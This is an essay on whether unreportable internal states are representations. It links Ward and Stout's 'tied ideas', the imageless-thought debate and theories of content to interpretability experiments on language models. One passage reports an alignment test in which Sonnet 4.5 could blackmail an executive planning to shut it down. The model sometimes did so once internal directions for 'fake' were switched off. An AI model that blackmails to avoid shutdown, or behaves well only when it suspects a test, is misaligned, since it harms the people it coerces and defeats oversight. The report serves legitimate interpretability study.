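# Whether internal states that shape output without appearing as discrete items are representations

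## What is being asked when we ask whether a hidden state is a representation?

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Minds and neural networks also contain states that change what the system does without appearing as separate items that anyone, the system included, can point to. Whether such states represent anything is an old dispute. Around 1900 the British psychologists James Ward and G. F. Stout wrote about implicit or "tied" ideas, effects of past experience that alter a present perception without occurring as separate ideas. Researchers can now measure and alter such states in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

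Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the reply. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers looked for this unstated step inside the model using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word, the lens gives a pattern of internal activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later. Partway through the computation, the pattern for "spider" was active. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model's top output changed from "8" to "6".

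To check whether the "spider" pattern simply has some "8" mixed into it, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate step took effect about 17 percent earlier in the computation, which suggests that the step comes before the answer and feeds it. Across 50 two-step prompts, exchanging the intermediate step made the expected new answer the top one in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had obtained a similar result by another method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but when they suppressed the activity they had labelled "Texas" and put in the activity for "California", it produced "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step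 route, and they say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Something inside the model correlates with spiders and affects the output. Whether it represents spiders depends on what "representation" means. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the engineering sense, in which a representation is any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. In that sense, it trivially represents spiders. Philosophers have usually required more than correlation or causal sensitivity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reserve the word for components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, use the neutral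 term "internal state" for anything that may or may not meet such a standard.

### Vehicle, content and error

A car's fuel gauge clearly meets the stricter standard. A float in the tank moves with the fuel level, and an electrical signal from the float moves a needle on the dashboard. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The content is what that position represents, for instance that the tank is half full. The two have different properties. The needle may be red and four centimetres long even though the fuel is neither, and only the content can be false.

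Suppose the float sticks and the needle stays at half while the tank drains. The gauge now misrepresents the fuel level, although the needle still follows the height of the float. If the needle represented whatever it followed, its reading would be correct and misrepresentation would be impossible. Landau and Keren retell the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this difficulty, in which a horse in poor light sets off the brain state that dogs normally set off. Unless something makes that state about dogs alone, rather than about dogs and badly lit horses, nobody has made a mistake. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises Fred Dretske's answer, an indicator represents a condition if its function is to indicate that condition. Engineers gave the gauge its function, but theories of representation differ on what could give one to a state in a brain or a trained network.

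How we interpret the spider experiment depends on how we settle this. After the exchange, the text still describes an animal that spins webs, but the active pattern is the one for "ant". If the pattern represents the animal, the researchers have produced a misrepresentation, and "6" follows correctly from a false premise. If the pattern is only a cause, they have replaced one cause with another and obtained a different effect, and nothing inside the model was mistaken. The measurements are the same under both interpretations. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), which moves internal states from one model to another, uses the distinction between vehicle and content to limit its causal claim. It adds that a system of symbols can be internally consistent without being connected to anything outside it.

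*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) separates two questions that are easily confused: whether language models rely on representations at all and, if they do, what those represent. Much research assumes that models do rely on representations, including work with probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. The word "feature" adds to the confusion because, as Williams and colleagues point out, researchers use it sometimes for a component inside the network (the vehicle of a representation) and sometimes for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge (its content).

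### What a language model consists of

Text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (In philosophy, a "tokened" state is instead one that is actually present while the system runs.) The network uses the sequence to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

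A network uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which stay the same whatever the input. The network computes activations for each input, so they change with it. The fact that spiders have eight legs is, loosely speaking, stored in the weights, whether or not the input mentions spiders. The "spider" pattern in the experiment is a pattern of activations. It arose while the model processed that sentence, and we would not expect a sentence about income tax to produce it.

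The activations at one point in a network form a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a layer of neurons, each number is the activity of one neuron. A direction in this space gives each number a fixed weight. To find how far an activation vector extends along a direction of length 1, one multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Neither neuron has an activity of 5, so a network can carry a quantity that isn't the activity of any single neuron. Researchers usually model a feature, meaning a property that the activations track, as a direction in this space.

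The computation passes through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result:

new vector = old vector + what the layer computed

Attention layers move information between token positions, while other layers work within a single position. Each layer adds its results to a shared vector at each position, so a vector from the middle of the stack is a sum of many contributions. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the top, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives the scores for the next token.

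The patterns that the Jacobian lens finds are directions in the residual stream, one for each token in the vocabulary. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers computed how much of each direction the activation contained. Write *h* for the activation, *V* for the two directions side by side, *c* for the two amounts, and σ(*c*) for the same amounts in reverse order. The altered activation is then

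*h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same. The researchers use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions make up. Models other than Anthropic's also have such directions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 other language models by adding the direction for each of 300 words to the residual stream, about halfway through the layers. In 18 of the models, for at least 92 percent of the words, adding the direction made its word score highest among 1,500 candidates. This is evidence that the directions push a model towards saying a word, which is simpler than being a step on the way to a different word.

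### Three ways of not being a discrete item

A fuel gauge has one needle, which shows one quantity and is in plain view. Someone who says that a state of a mind or a network is not a discrete item may be denying that it has any one of these three features.

**A shared state** is present in the system but uses parts that other states also use. Lindsey and colleagues note that the neurons of a language model typically take part in many seemingly unrelated functions. This is thought to be partly due to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. The Jacobian lens yields more word directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so these directions, which include the one for "spider", cannot all be at right angles.

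**Tacit information** is information that a system acts on because of how the system is built, without any state that carries the information as content. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Its predictions are perfect and always follow the rules, but it never contains a state whose content is a rule. In a network, the information might lie in the weights. It might also lie in the order of processing. For example, a chess program that examines checks before other moves gives checks priority without storing a ranking of moves.

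**An unreportable state** is present, and may even have a dedicated neuron, but the system cannot describe it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that got its last digit from a memorised table. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

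None of these is a sign of another. The lens directions overlap, yet the model can report what they carry. When a user's question asked whether the model detected an implanted thought, and the researchers added the direction for "lightning" to the activations on that question, the model named lightning. With other words, the same procedure worked in most trials. A state can also be nearly discrete without the model being able to report it. Li and colleagues discuss a network from 2017, trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron predicted whether a review was favourable as well as the best methods of the time did. (A later paper raised questions about the neuron's role in the network's own predictions.) The neuron is nearly as discrete as a needle on a dial, but the network only continues reviews, so it cannot answer a question about its neurons.

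Tacit information differs somewhat from the other cases because it involves no state, so one cannot ask whether the state shares its neurons. People can still mistake the other cases for it. Claude can continue a passage of fixed line width and break the lines at about the right column, and its activations encode the length of the line. But the lens shows no numbers during this task, and swapping the directions for one range of line lengths with those for another does not move the break. An observer with only the lens might therefore conclude that nothing in the model tracks line length. When the model was asked how long the line was, number words appeared in the lens and it answered "46", so whether a state is reportable can depend on the task. A correct report also does not rule out tacit information. If someone attached a help page with the rules to the tic-tac-toe program, the program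 could print the rules on request while still taking every prediction from the table.

### What depends on the answer

People naturally explain the spider case by saying that the model works out which animal it is and then recalls how many legs the animal has. If the intermediate state is a representation, that explanation can be literally true, because the steps are connected by what they are about. Otherwise it is shorthand for a causal chain between patterns of numbers. The shorthand may be very good, and someone who uses it will correctly predict what happens when "ant" replaces "spider". Landau and Keren accept such talk in engineering but object to basing larger conclusions on it, such as the claim that different models are converging on the structure of reality. Li and colleagues recall heated conversations about what networks learn in which it was unclear what people were arguing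 about.

The question also has practical consequences for what someone reading a model's activations may claim. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), an account of the research for general readers, describes the lens as "a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying". In one of its examples, a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did after the researchers switched off the directions for such words.

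The experiment by itself supports only the claim that states which dispose the model towards words like "fake" were active, and that removing them changed what the model did. For an auditor to conclude that the model had taken the scenario to be staged, the states must also be representations, and of the right kind. A list of words does not specify what is fake. Williams and colleagues make the general point that a state might stand for an object or a property without standing for a whole fact, and that believing a fact differs from intending to bring it about.

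The same gap affects attempts to detect lies by comparing a model's internal states with its output. On the usual definition, a speaker who lies does not believe what they assert, so Williams and colleagues observe that such a detector needs the model to have beliefs, or close functional equivalents, that it can read. Shared states would be harder to read, because a measurement along one direction also picks up some of the signal from neighbouring directions. Tacit information would leave the detector with no state to read. Asking the model about an unreportable state will not help, so reading the activations may be the only way to find it. If the states turn out not to be beliefs, a mismatch could still warn an auditor that an output is likely to mislead, but the auditor could not call it a lie in the ordinary sense.

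## What did psychologists around 1900 mean by an implicit idea?

James Ward, a professor at Cambridge, and his former student G. F. Stout used "idea" to mean a thought or mental picture of something, as opposed to a perception of it. Smelling coffee is a perception, and remembering the smell is an idea. An implicit idea falls between the two, as an effect of past experience on a present perception. Ward and Stout had no way of recording what happened inside a brain, so they argued from everyday perception, animal behaviour and what people could notice in their own minds.

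Ward's *Psychological Principles* (1920; first published in 1918) expands his article for the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It describes a penguin on a remote rock that does not stir when the first human visitor lands. After the man has molested it on two or three visits, the penguin is as wary as any other bird. The friends of a traveller who has been away for years also recognise him, but something in his voice brings back many memories. Ward complained that psychologists had described the penguin's kind of recognition as if it were the friends' kind. People have the penguin's kind too. Most of us recognise the smell of violets each spring, but few can recall it once the flowers have gone.

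### Familiarity without stored copies

Ward wrote *A* for a new perception or movement, and *A*γ once enough repetition had made the perception familiar or the movement easy. The γ stands for that familiarity or ease. Familiarity seemed to him much the same whatever a person had become familiar with, so he looked for its source in the person rather than in the thing perceived. He did not identify it with pleasure, since some pains are familiar and familiar things can bore us.

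The rival account came from the associationists, who explained the mind as a set of separate sensations and ideas that experience links together. One of them, Alexander Bain, had written that the sight of the full moon at once produces in him a state arising from all his earlier impressions of it "added together". Ward puts this in symbols:

*A* + *a*ₙ + … + *a*₃ + *a*₂ + *a*₁

Each *a* stands for what remains of one earlier sighting of the moon. Ward agreed that we had seen the moon before, that we recognise it only because we attended to it then, and that recognition is immediate. But he denied that the earlier experiences were all alike, that they survive unaltered, and that recognising the moon consists in adding them up.

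Ward's main evidence came from skills. A child's first strokes with a pen are clumsy, and practised handwriting may keep nothing of them, so there are no identical performances to add together. A sum of everything the child had written would presumably contain far more bad strokes than good ones. Ward also considered a blacksmith who, after years of practice, does the same physical work with his hammer as he did at the start. The work no longer takes the same effort, so the experience is different. The ring-plover, a wading bird, can run as soon as it leaves the egg, whereas a kitten moves with that ease only after many trials. If the two animals then have the same sense of ease, it cannot consist of a store of past attempts.

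The plover argument depends on what a hatchling feels, which nobody can check. An associationist could also accept the point about skills but reply that seeing is different, because the moon's disc is the same each time we look. Ward answered that our perception of the disc develops even though the disc doesn't change. People learn to see as well as to write, and a child who at first confuses M with W later sees them as distinct.

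Associationists sometimes spoke of "mental chemistry", in which ideas fuse so completely that nobody can separate them again. Ward thought the comparison failed at the most important point. Chemists can usually recover the elements from a compound, which is our reason for believing that it is made of them. If nobody can ever recover the earlier impressions from the present perception, we have no such reason to think that it is made of them. Ward preferred to compare perception to growth, as when a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and can no longer be found in it.

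### How a tied idea becomes free

Experience has still added something to the perception, though not copies. Ward calls this addition an embryonic idea, which is more than the bare perception but less than an idea that could occur by itself. Unlike a memory, it has no date, and the person cannot think about it apart from the thing perceived. He credits the term "tied" or implicit idea to the German philosopher Moritz Drobisch (1842) and the Danish philosopher Harald Höffding (1889). Höffding also described a "quality of familiarity" (*Bekanntheitsqualität*), the source of Ward's γ.

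Ward rejected two other descriptions of the added element. Some psychologists called it a subconscious idea because people could not find it by examining their experience directly. Ward thought this description was too weak. He thought "representation" was too strong if the word implied that a free idea was present alongside the perception. A tied idea may or may not later develop into a free one.

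Ward used "representation" more narrowly than philosophers do today, to mean something that presents a thing again, as a memory or a mental picture does. When he hesitates to call a tied idea a representation, he is denying that it can occur by itself, but he leaves open whether it stands for something and whether it can be wrong.

Ward used the moments just after a perception to show that an idea can exist while still depending on the senses. We may ignore a knock at the door and then notice it a few moments later through an image that has lasted. The image is clear enough to compare with a second sound, but Ward concluded from the physiologist Ernst Weber's experiments with weights and lines that such images weaken considerably within 10 seconds and probably lose everything distinctive within 100. The original perception sustains the image while it lasts, and we cannot bring it back at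 will once it has gone.

Tied ideas are also evident in expectations. In what Ward calls preperception, the sight of ice gives us a "forefeel" of its coldness, and the smell of roasting meat gives us a foretaste. The expectation of cold is part of how the ice appears, not a prediction we make after seeing it, and the expectation and the appearance remain undivided as long as the expectation proves correct.

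They separate when the expectation fails. A traveller greets a farm worker who turns out to be a scarecrow, or someone tastes what looked like sugar and finds that it is salt. What the person took the thing to be is now distinct from what is there, and Ward thought this was probably the earliest way a tied idea becomes free. He imagines an animal that has made such mistakes and then meets something that might be a weasel, from which it should retreat, or a rabbit, at which it should spring. Before, the animal would have perceived one or the other and acted, but now both possibilities are present as ideas and it waits.

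Ward expected free ideas to appear mainly in animals whose perceptions combine several senses, and he found some support in experiments on fish. A dogfish, which finds food by smell alone, no longer fed spontaneously after an experimenter cut its olfactory bulbs, while a carp, which finds food by sight, continued to do so after losing its forebrain. The biologist William Bateson had seen soles bury themselves when he struck at them with a net, so they could evidently see. Yet they ignored a worm hanging on a thread just above their heads and kept feeling for it along the bottom of the tank. Ward inferred that for these fish the sight of a thing does not bring back its smell, and that they therefore have no object about which an expectation could fail in the required way. The experiments show only which sense guides feeding, so they are at best indirect evidence about ideas.

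The scarecrow is more important for the question of representation. The traveller made a mistake because of what his past experience added to what he saw. A tied idea therefore seems to contribute to error, although this leaves open whether the idea itself was wrong or only the perception as a whole.

### Stout's series

Stout (1919), in *A Manual of Psychology*, works out the same thought in more detail. He asks the reader to say "fructify", "mystify", "identify" and "simplify", which all end in the same sound. By the time we reach that sound, the earlier sounds that distinguish the words have gone, yet we know which word we have said. The earlier sounds must therefore be affecting our experience of the last one. Similarly, the last note of a melody may be the only note we are hearing, but we hear it as the end of that melody, and a wrong note in its place would spoil the whole.

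Stout uses letters for the items in such a series. When *b* occurs, *a* is over but has left an after-effect, *m*₁. When *c* occurs, *a* and *b* have together left *m*₂, and so on:

*a*, *bm*₁, *cm*₂, *dm*₃

The joint effect of *a*, *b* and *c* survives in *m*₃, though no copy of them does, and it makes the experience of *d* different from what it would have been if *d* had come first. Stout thinks "meaning" or "significance" is the only suitable ordinary word for *m*, the character that an item has for us because it belongs to a particular whole. He does not claim that all meaning arises this way. A sensation of yellow may carry the thought of something yellow from the first, but the further thought that the yellow thing is juicy, rough to the touch and sweet has to come from experience.

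Stout distinguishes *m* from what he calls a cumulative disposition, the lasting trace that the series leaves in the mind. The disposition persists while we think about something else, whereas *m* occurs only when something excites the disposition. A network's weights similarly persist while its activations come and go. When the series begins a second time, *a* excites the disposition left by the whole series, so *a* has a meaning from the start. Someone who knows a tune recognises it after a few notes without needing to go through the rest, even silently. If a speaker begins "Twice one is two, twice two", a listener who knows the multiplication table knows what follows without reciting it.

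Stout has to explain why *m* is more than a name for the fact that earlier items make a difference. With adults he can appeal to experience, because we can notice that the last note sounds like an ending, but with animals he has only their behaviour.

### The chick and the caterpillar

Stout took his main animal example from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan. A newly hatched chick pecks at all kinds of small objects. The first time it meets a cinnabar caterpillar, it seizes the caterpillar and then drops it in disgust. The next time, it looks at the caterpillar suspiciously and does not peck. Stout says that the sight of the caterpillar now means the experiences that followed the first peck. The sight can have the same effect as those experiences without bringing them back, just as a five-pound note could buy what five gold sovereigns could without containing them.

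Other psychologists explained the chick's refusal by saying that the sight of the caterpillar revives a faint sensation of disgust. Disgust made the chick drop the caterpillar the first time, so revived disgust makes it refuse the caterpillar the second time. Stout replied that this theory predicts the wrong behaviour. The sight of a small object prompts a chick to peck and seize, whereas disgust prompts it to throw out whatever is in its beak. If the chick merely saw the caterpillar and felt disgust at the same time, each should prompt its own movement, and the two movements should interfere only where they are physically incompatible. The chick should then confusedly mix pecking and ejecting, or switch between them, but it holds back instead.

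Stout allowed that the chick may well feel some disgust. He thought the disgust could make the meaning of the sight more explicit, but only if the sight already had a meaning. The disgust alone could not explain the avoidance, and it might not be necessary.

The argument relies on the weak premise that a revived sensation can prompt only the movement that the original sensation prompted. Disgust might inhibit the whole activity of eating, including the first peck, which would also explain why the chick holds back. Or the first experience may have weakened the connection between that pattern of markings and pecking. In that case the chick would avoid the caterpillar even though no state inside the chick meant anything.

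Stout accepted that training can work in that way. He retells the story of a former soldier working as a waiter, who was carrying a pile of plates when someone called out "Attention!" His hands went to his sides and he dropped the plates. Drill had fixed the movement so firmly that it happened without thought. According to Stout, a habit becomes this automatic after recurring often under the same conditions. The chick learned from a single encounter, and what it learned served its search for food, so its case seems different from the soldier's. But a single bad experience might also be enough to weaken a connection. The caterpillar case is therefore better evidence against revived disgust than for meaning.

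### From a cold look to a train of thought

Stout calls a revived meaning an idea because it would be awkward not to. Someone who reads "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" may at once have Thomas Gray's *Elegy* in mind without recalling another line, and it is still natural to say that the line called up the idea of the poem. Stout calls this idea implicit because it involves details, such as the other lines, that the reader has not unfolded. He calls it tied because it stays attached to the words that suggested it and does not continue by itself when they have gone. If the reader goes on to recite the poem silently, each line becomes a separate idea.

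The same is true of perception. When we see an orange and recognise it, our senses supply a patch of colour on one side of a round thing, and everything else about the orange comes from past experience. We need not picture its pulp or its far side, or have a separate image of its taste. According to Stout, our surprise when an orange turns out to be wax, or when a jug we thought was full of water turns out to be empty, reveals how much we had been supplying.

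In other cases past experience alters the sensation itself. Ice has a cold look, not just the look of something that would feel cold, and Stout thinks it would have looked warm if it had always felt warm. Following Ward, he calls this complication. He also gives the example of polished armour, which looks hard, smooth and cold. As Ward observed, that look lasts as long as we see the armour, whereas thoughts of tournaments and crusades come to mind one after another and can continue without the armour in sight.

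People can report a complication, as when they say that ice looks cold, but they cannot inspect the coldness separately from the look. Stout says that any attempt to do so destroys both. The elements are less tightly joined when touch is combined with sight. When we feel an object with our eyes closed, we usually need only a little reflection to notice a visual element, which easily turns into a picture.

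An idea can also be explicit and still be tied. A hunter who sees a tiger may form a distinct mental picture of its leap. The picture helps him to take in his situation and act, but doesn't set him thinking about the habits of tigers or earlier hunts. Somebody feeling for a box of matches in the dark may picture the sideboard as a hand passes over it, or the coal scuttle as a foot knocks against it. In both cases the picture is a separate item that the person could describe, but it appears only as a supplement to what they are perceiving. Free ideas can run on without reference to the surroundings, as when John Stuart Mill composed much of his *Logic* while walking through London to and from his office.

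These cases show that "implicit" and "tied" mean different things, even though Stout often uses them together. An idea is implicit if the person who has it has not distinguished its details, and tied if it cannot outlast the perception it belongs to. The picture of the tiger's leap is tied but not implicit. Someone who asks whether an internal state is a discrete item might be asking about either property.

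### Pillsbury's misprints

Most of this evidence consists of examples that readers must try on themselves. Stout also reports an experiment by the American psychologist Walter Pillsbury, who asked people to read misspelt words shown on a screen for about a fifth of a second each. They usually misread the words without noticing the misspelling. In some trials, Pillsbury called out a related word just before the printed one appeared. Someone who has just heard "doctor", for instance, might be more likely to read "nurze" as "nurse". People always overlooked many more misspellings when they heard a related word first.

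The spoken word influenced what people read even though it rarely brought the printed word to mind beforehand as a separate idea. In most trials, people noticed the relation between the two words only after seeing the printed one. An associationist might say that the spoken word made people expect the printed word, and that they then saw what they were expecting. But in the very few trials where the printed word did come to mind first, people noticed the misprints about as often as they did without any spoken word.

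This is better evidence than the cold look of ice, because Pillsbury changed one thing and counted its effect on errors. But the expected word came to mind in very few trials, so the comparison with those trials is not strong, and Pillsbury had to rely on people's reports to identify them. Stout calls the effect facilitation, in which one experience makes another more likely without reviving anything, and does not count it as a tied idea. The spoken word left the reader in a state that favoured some readings over others, but the experiment doesn't settle whether that state was about anything.

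Facilitation can last much longer than a moment. Stout cites a paper on forgetting for the observation that a barrister may know all about how cogwheels are made for as long as a case requires it, then soon forget it. A general interest in the case, along with what Stout describes as a sense of having something on one's mind, keeps the knowledge ready even when the barrister is not thinking about cogwheels.

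### Are there thoughts without images?

Stout argued that implicit ideas are not just ordinary images too faint to notice. When we notice a sound that has been going on for some time, we are usually aware that it was already there. But when we examine what we mean by "wealth", the images we eventually find seem to arise as we look, and we do not recognise them as having been there before. Stout concluded that we had understood the word without them. He called the vague experiences that fill the gaps between images "imageless presentations". A writer has such an experience, for example, when considering what to say next with no definite picture or word in mind.

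Stout gives much of the credit for this to the American psychologist William James, whose *Principles of Psychology* appeared in 1890. James compared traditional psychologists to people who say that a river consists only of pailfuls and barrelfuls of water. Even if the pails were standing in the stream, free water would flow between them. In the same way, he said, a "halo or penumbra", which he also called a fringe, surrounds every definite image in the mind. It includes a sense of where the image came from and where it is leading, and James thought that the image's value lay in it. When we try to recall a forgotten name, the gap in our thoughts is specific enough that we reject wrong names as soon as someone proposes them. A fringe differs slightly from a tied idea. It can surround any thought, including a free one, whereas a tied idea belongs to something the person is perceiving.

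After 1900, psychologists tried to settle the matter in the laboratory. In *Imageless Thought*, Angell separates two questions they were discussing. The main one was whether much of our thinking goes on without discernible images. The other was whether a voluntary action can begin from a "pure thought", without any sensation or image.

The best-known experiments were done in Oswald Külpe's group at the University of Würzburg. Karl Marbe asked people to make simple judgements, such as which of two weights was heavier, and to report straight afterwards what had passed through their minds. They mentioned sensations and images, but he found nothing among these that turned an experience into a judgement. They also described states of doubt or hesitation that they could not break down into images, and the group called these *Bewusstseinslagen*, or conscious attitudes.

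Henry Watt showed people a printed noun and asked for a word related to it in a particular way, such as the name of a larger class the thing belonged to or the name of one of its parts. To get fuller reports, he divided each trial into four periods (the preparation, the appearance of the word, the search for an answer and the answer itself) and asked people to describe one period at a time. He found that people might think of the task while preparing, but once the word appeared, a suitable answer often came without their thinking of the task again.

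Narziss Ach developed this result in a book of 1905. He showed people cards with pairs of digits after telling them what to do with the digits. Someone who sees a 6 and a 2 will answer "eight" if told to add and "four" if told to subtract. Past experience links the digits with both answers, so those links alone cannot explain why the person gives one rather than the other. Ach said that the instruction sets up a determining tendency, which steers the person towards an answer that fits the goal even when they are not thinking of it. In one case he gave the instructions to a subject under hypnosis. After waking, the subject added the first pair of digits and subtracted the second, as instructed, but could not explain why he had given those answers.

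E. B. Titchener of Cornell University defended the view that conscious thought consists of sensations, images and feelings. In *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes*, he argued against the Würzburg group that properly trained observers do find sensory material in the supposedly imageless states, such as a slight tension in the muscles or a fragment of a picture or a word. He thought the Würzburg observers had reported what they were thinking about instead of describing the experience of thinking it. Much like Stout, he held that meaning depends on context, but he took that context to consist of further sensations and images. He added that when a meaning is very familiar, the nervous system may carry it with nothing in consciousness. On his view, an implicit idea would be either a faint image or a fact about the brain.

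According to the standard history in The Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006), both camps relied on people who examined their own experience, and the dispute was long and inconclusive because they got different results. Each side could explain away the other's results. Titchener could say that a better-trained observer would have found an image where a person in Würzburg found none, and the Würzburg group could reply that training had taught people at Cornell to look for the muscle tensions they found. Stout's remark about "wealth" adds a further difficulty, since looking may produce the image that the observer then reports, and neither side had another way to find out what was there beforehand.

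Even if everyone had accepted a person's report of what they noticed, part of the question would have remained open. If a faint image accompanied every thought, the image might carry the thought or merely occur at the same time, and the report would not show which.

In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) called "introspection" a highly equivocal term and warned that the procedure people meant by it might be scientifically illegitimate or even imaginary. He proposed to keep the name for methods that psychologists had actually used and that were fit for science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*, some German psychologists gave up the experimental study of thinking for interpretive studies of whole persons, and became more interested in people's values and motives than in their mental images.

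*Introspection and the Würzburg School* rejects later writers' usual conclusion that the Würzburg group failed because introspection is subjective and flawed. It points out that the group's work prepared the way for important developments in experimental psychology. Ach's tendencies are a good example, because the main evidence for them does not depend on introspection. An experimenter can change the instruction, keep the digits the same and write down the answer, whether or not the person reports an image. This shows that the instruction left something in the person that was still at work when the card appeared. It does not show whether this was conscious, or whether it stood for the goal or merely made one answer more likely than another.

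## What must a state do to count as a representation?

Martínez (2025) says in *Mental Representation* that scientists posit representations to explain how a cognitive system performs a task. Few dispute this, but theorists disagree about what a state must do to count as a representation. Some require only that it vary with something in the world, while others require that it have a function it can fail to perform, or that its content help explain what the system achieves.

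Stout's chick, which held back from a cinnabar caterpillar after one disgusting mouthful, is a good test case. Suppose the sight of the caterpillar's black and yellow bands now produces a state *S* in the chick's brain that stops the peck. The chick cannot report *S* and presumably does not notice it. Stout thought the sight had acquired a meaning, but perhaps experience had only altered a connection between the chick's eyes and its beak.

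### Carrying information

On the most permissive view, *S* represents caterpillars if it carries information about them, meaning that *S* and caterpillars are statistically dependent. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers use the word "representation", and they call this one Level 1. At this level, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

Mutual information measures the dependence in bits. Suppose that half the small objects a chick meets are cinnabar caterpillars, and that *S* occurs in 90 percent of its encounters with them and in 10 percent of its encounters with anything else. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

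| | Caterpillar | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| *S* occurs | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| *S* does not occur | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each row and each column adds up to 0.5. If *S* had nothing to do with caterpillars, every cell would therefore contain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Mutual information compares the actual probabilities with those:

*I* = 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

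A perfect indicator would carry 1 bit here, and an unrelated state would carry none.

If the chick's wiring were reversed, so that *S* occurred in 10 percent of encounters with caterpillars and 90 percent of the others, the numbers in the table would change places and the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits. But if *S* still stopped the peck, the chick would eat most of the caterpillars and refuse most of its food. Mutual information measures how much someone could learn from *S*, and someone who knew about the reversal could learn just as much as before. Baker and colleagues make the same point with glasses whose prisms flip the image entering the eyes. People who put them on reach to the wrong side of things, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, even though their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

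Carrying information also doesn't give a state one specific content. *S* carries information about black and yellow bands, about a bitter taste and about the light falling on the chick's retina. Mutual information is symmetrical too, so the caterpillar carries 0.53 bits about *S*. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that, at Level 1, causes represent their effects as well as the other way round. Unnoticed states therefore qualify easily as representations, but so does nearly everything else in the chick. That breadth doesn't matter to an engineer comparing two ways of encoding an image, but it makes the criterion less useful for deciding whether *S* is more like a thought or a reflex.

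The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to develop a stricter account from the same material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, his 1981 book started from the mathematical theory of information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give his definition in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*: under suitable background conditions, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state, is 1. By that standard, *S* does not carry the information that a caterpillar is present, because the probability given *S* is only 0.9. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability, which *S* does, from 0.5 to 0.9.

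Dretske's definition rules out error, because a state cannot carry the information that a caterpillar is present when none is. To allow for error, he said that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period, and that after this period it can occur when what it represents is absent. Jerry Fodor objected that this relies too heavily on when the learning period ends. If a banded twig triggers *S* a week later, one would presumably have triggered it during the learning period too, if it had been there. So even then *S* carried only the information that a caterpillar or a banded twig was present, and its response to the twig is not a mistake.

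### Having a job

Most theorists who want to allow for error now appeal to functions, because a state can have the function of indicating something and still fail to indicate it. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* calls this the most popular solution.

In a later theory, published in 1988, Dretske explained how a state might acquire such a function. Applied to the chick, the theory is that before the chick had ever met a caterpillar, its visual system already went into some state when black and yellow bands were in view. Tasting the disgusting caterpillar then made that state cause the chick to hold back, because the state indicated that kind of caterpillar. From then on, the state's function was to indicate such caterpillars. When a banded twig triggers the state, the state fails to perform this function and the chick misrepresents the twig.

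If Dretske is right, Stout's explanation and the one about an altered connection are compatible. Experience altered a connection, and the reason it did so gives *S* its meaning, whether or not the chick notices *S*.

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, starts with whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. On her account, the state's content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer's response to help on the past occasions that explain why the arrangement survived. In her best-known example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. Diving has helped them only when there was danger, so the slap means danger.

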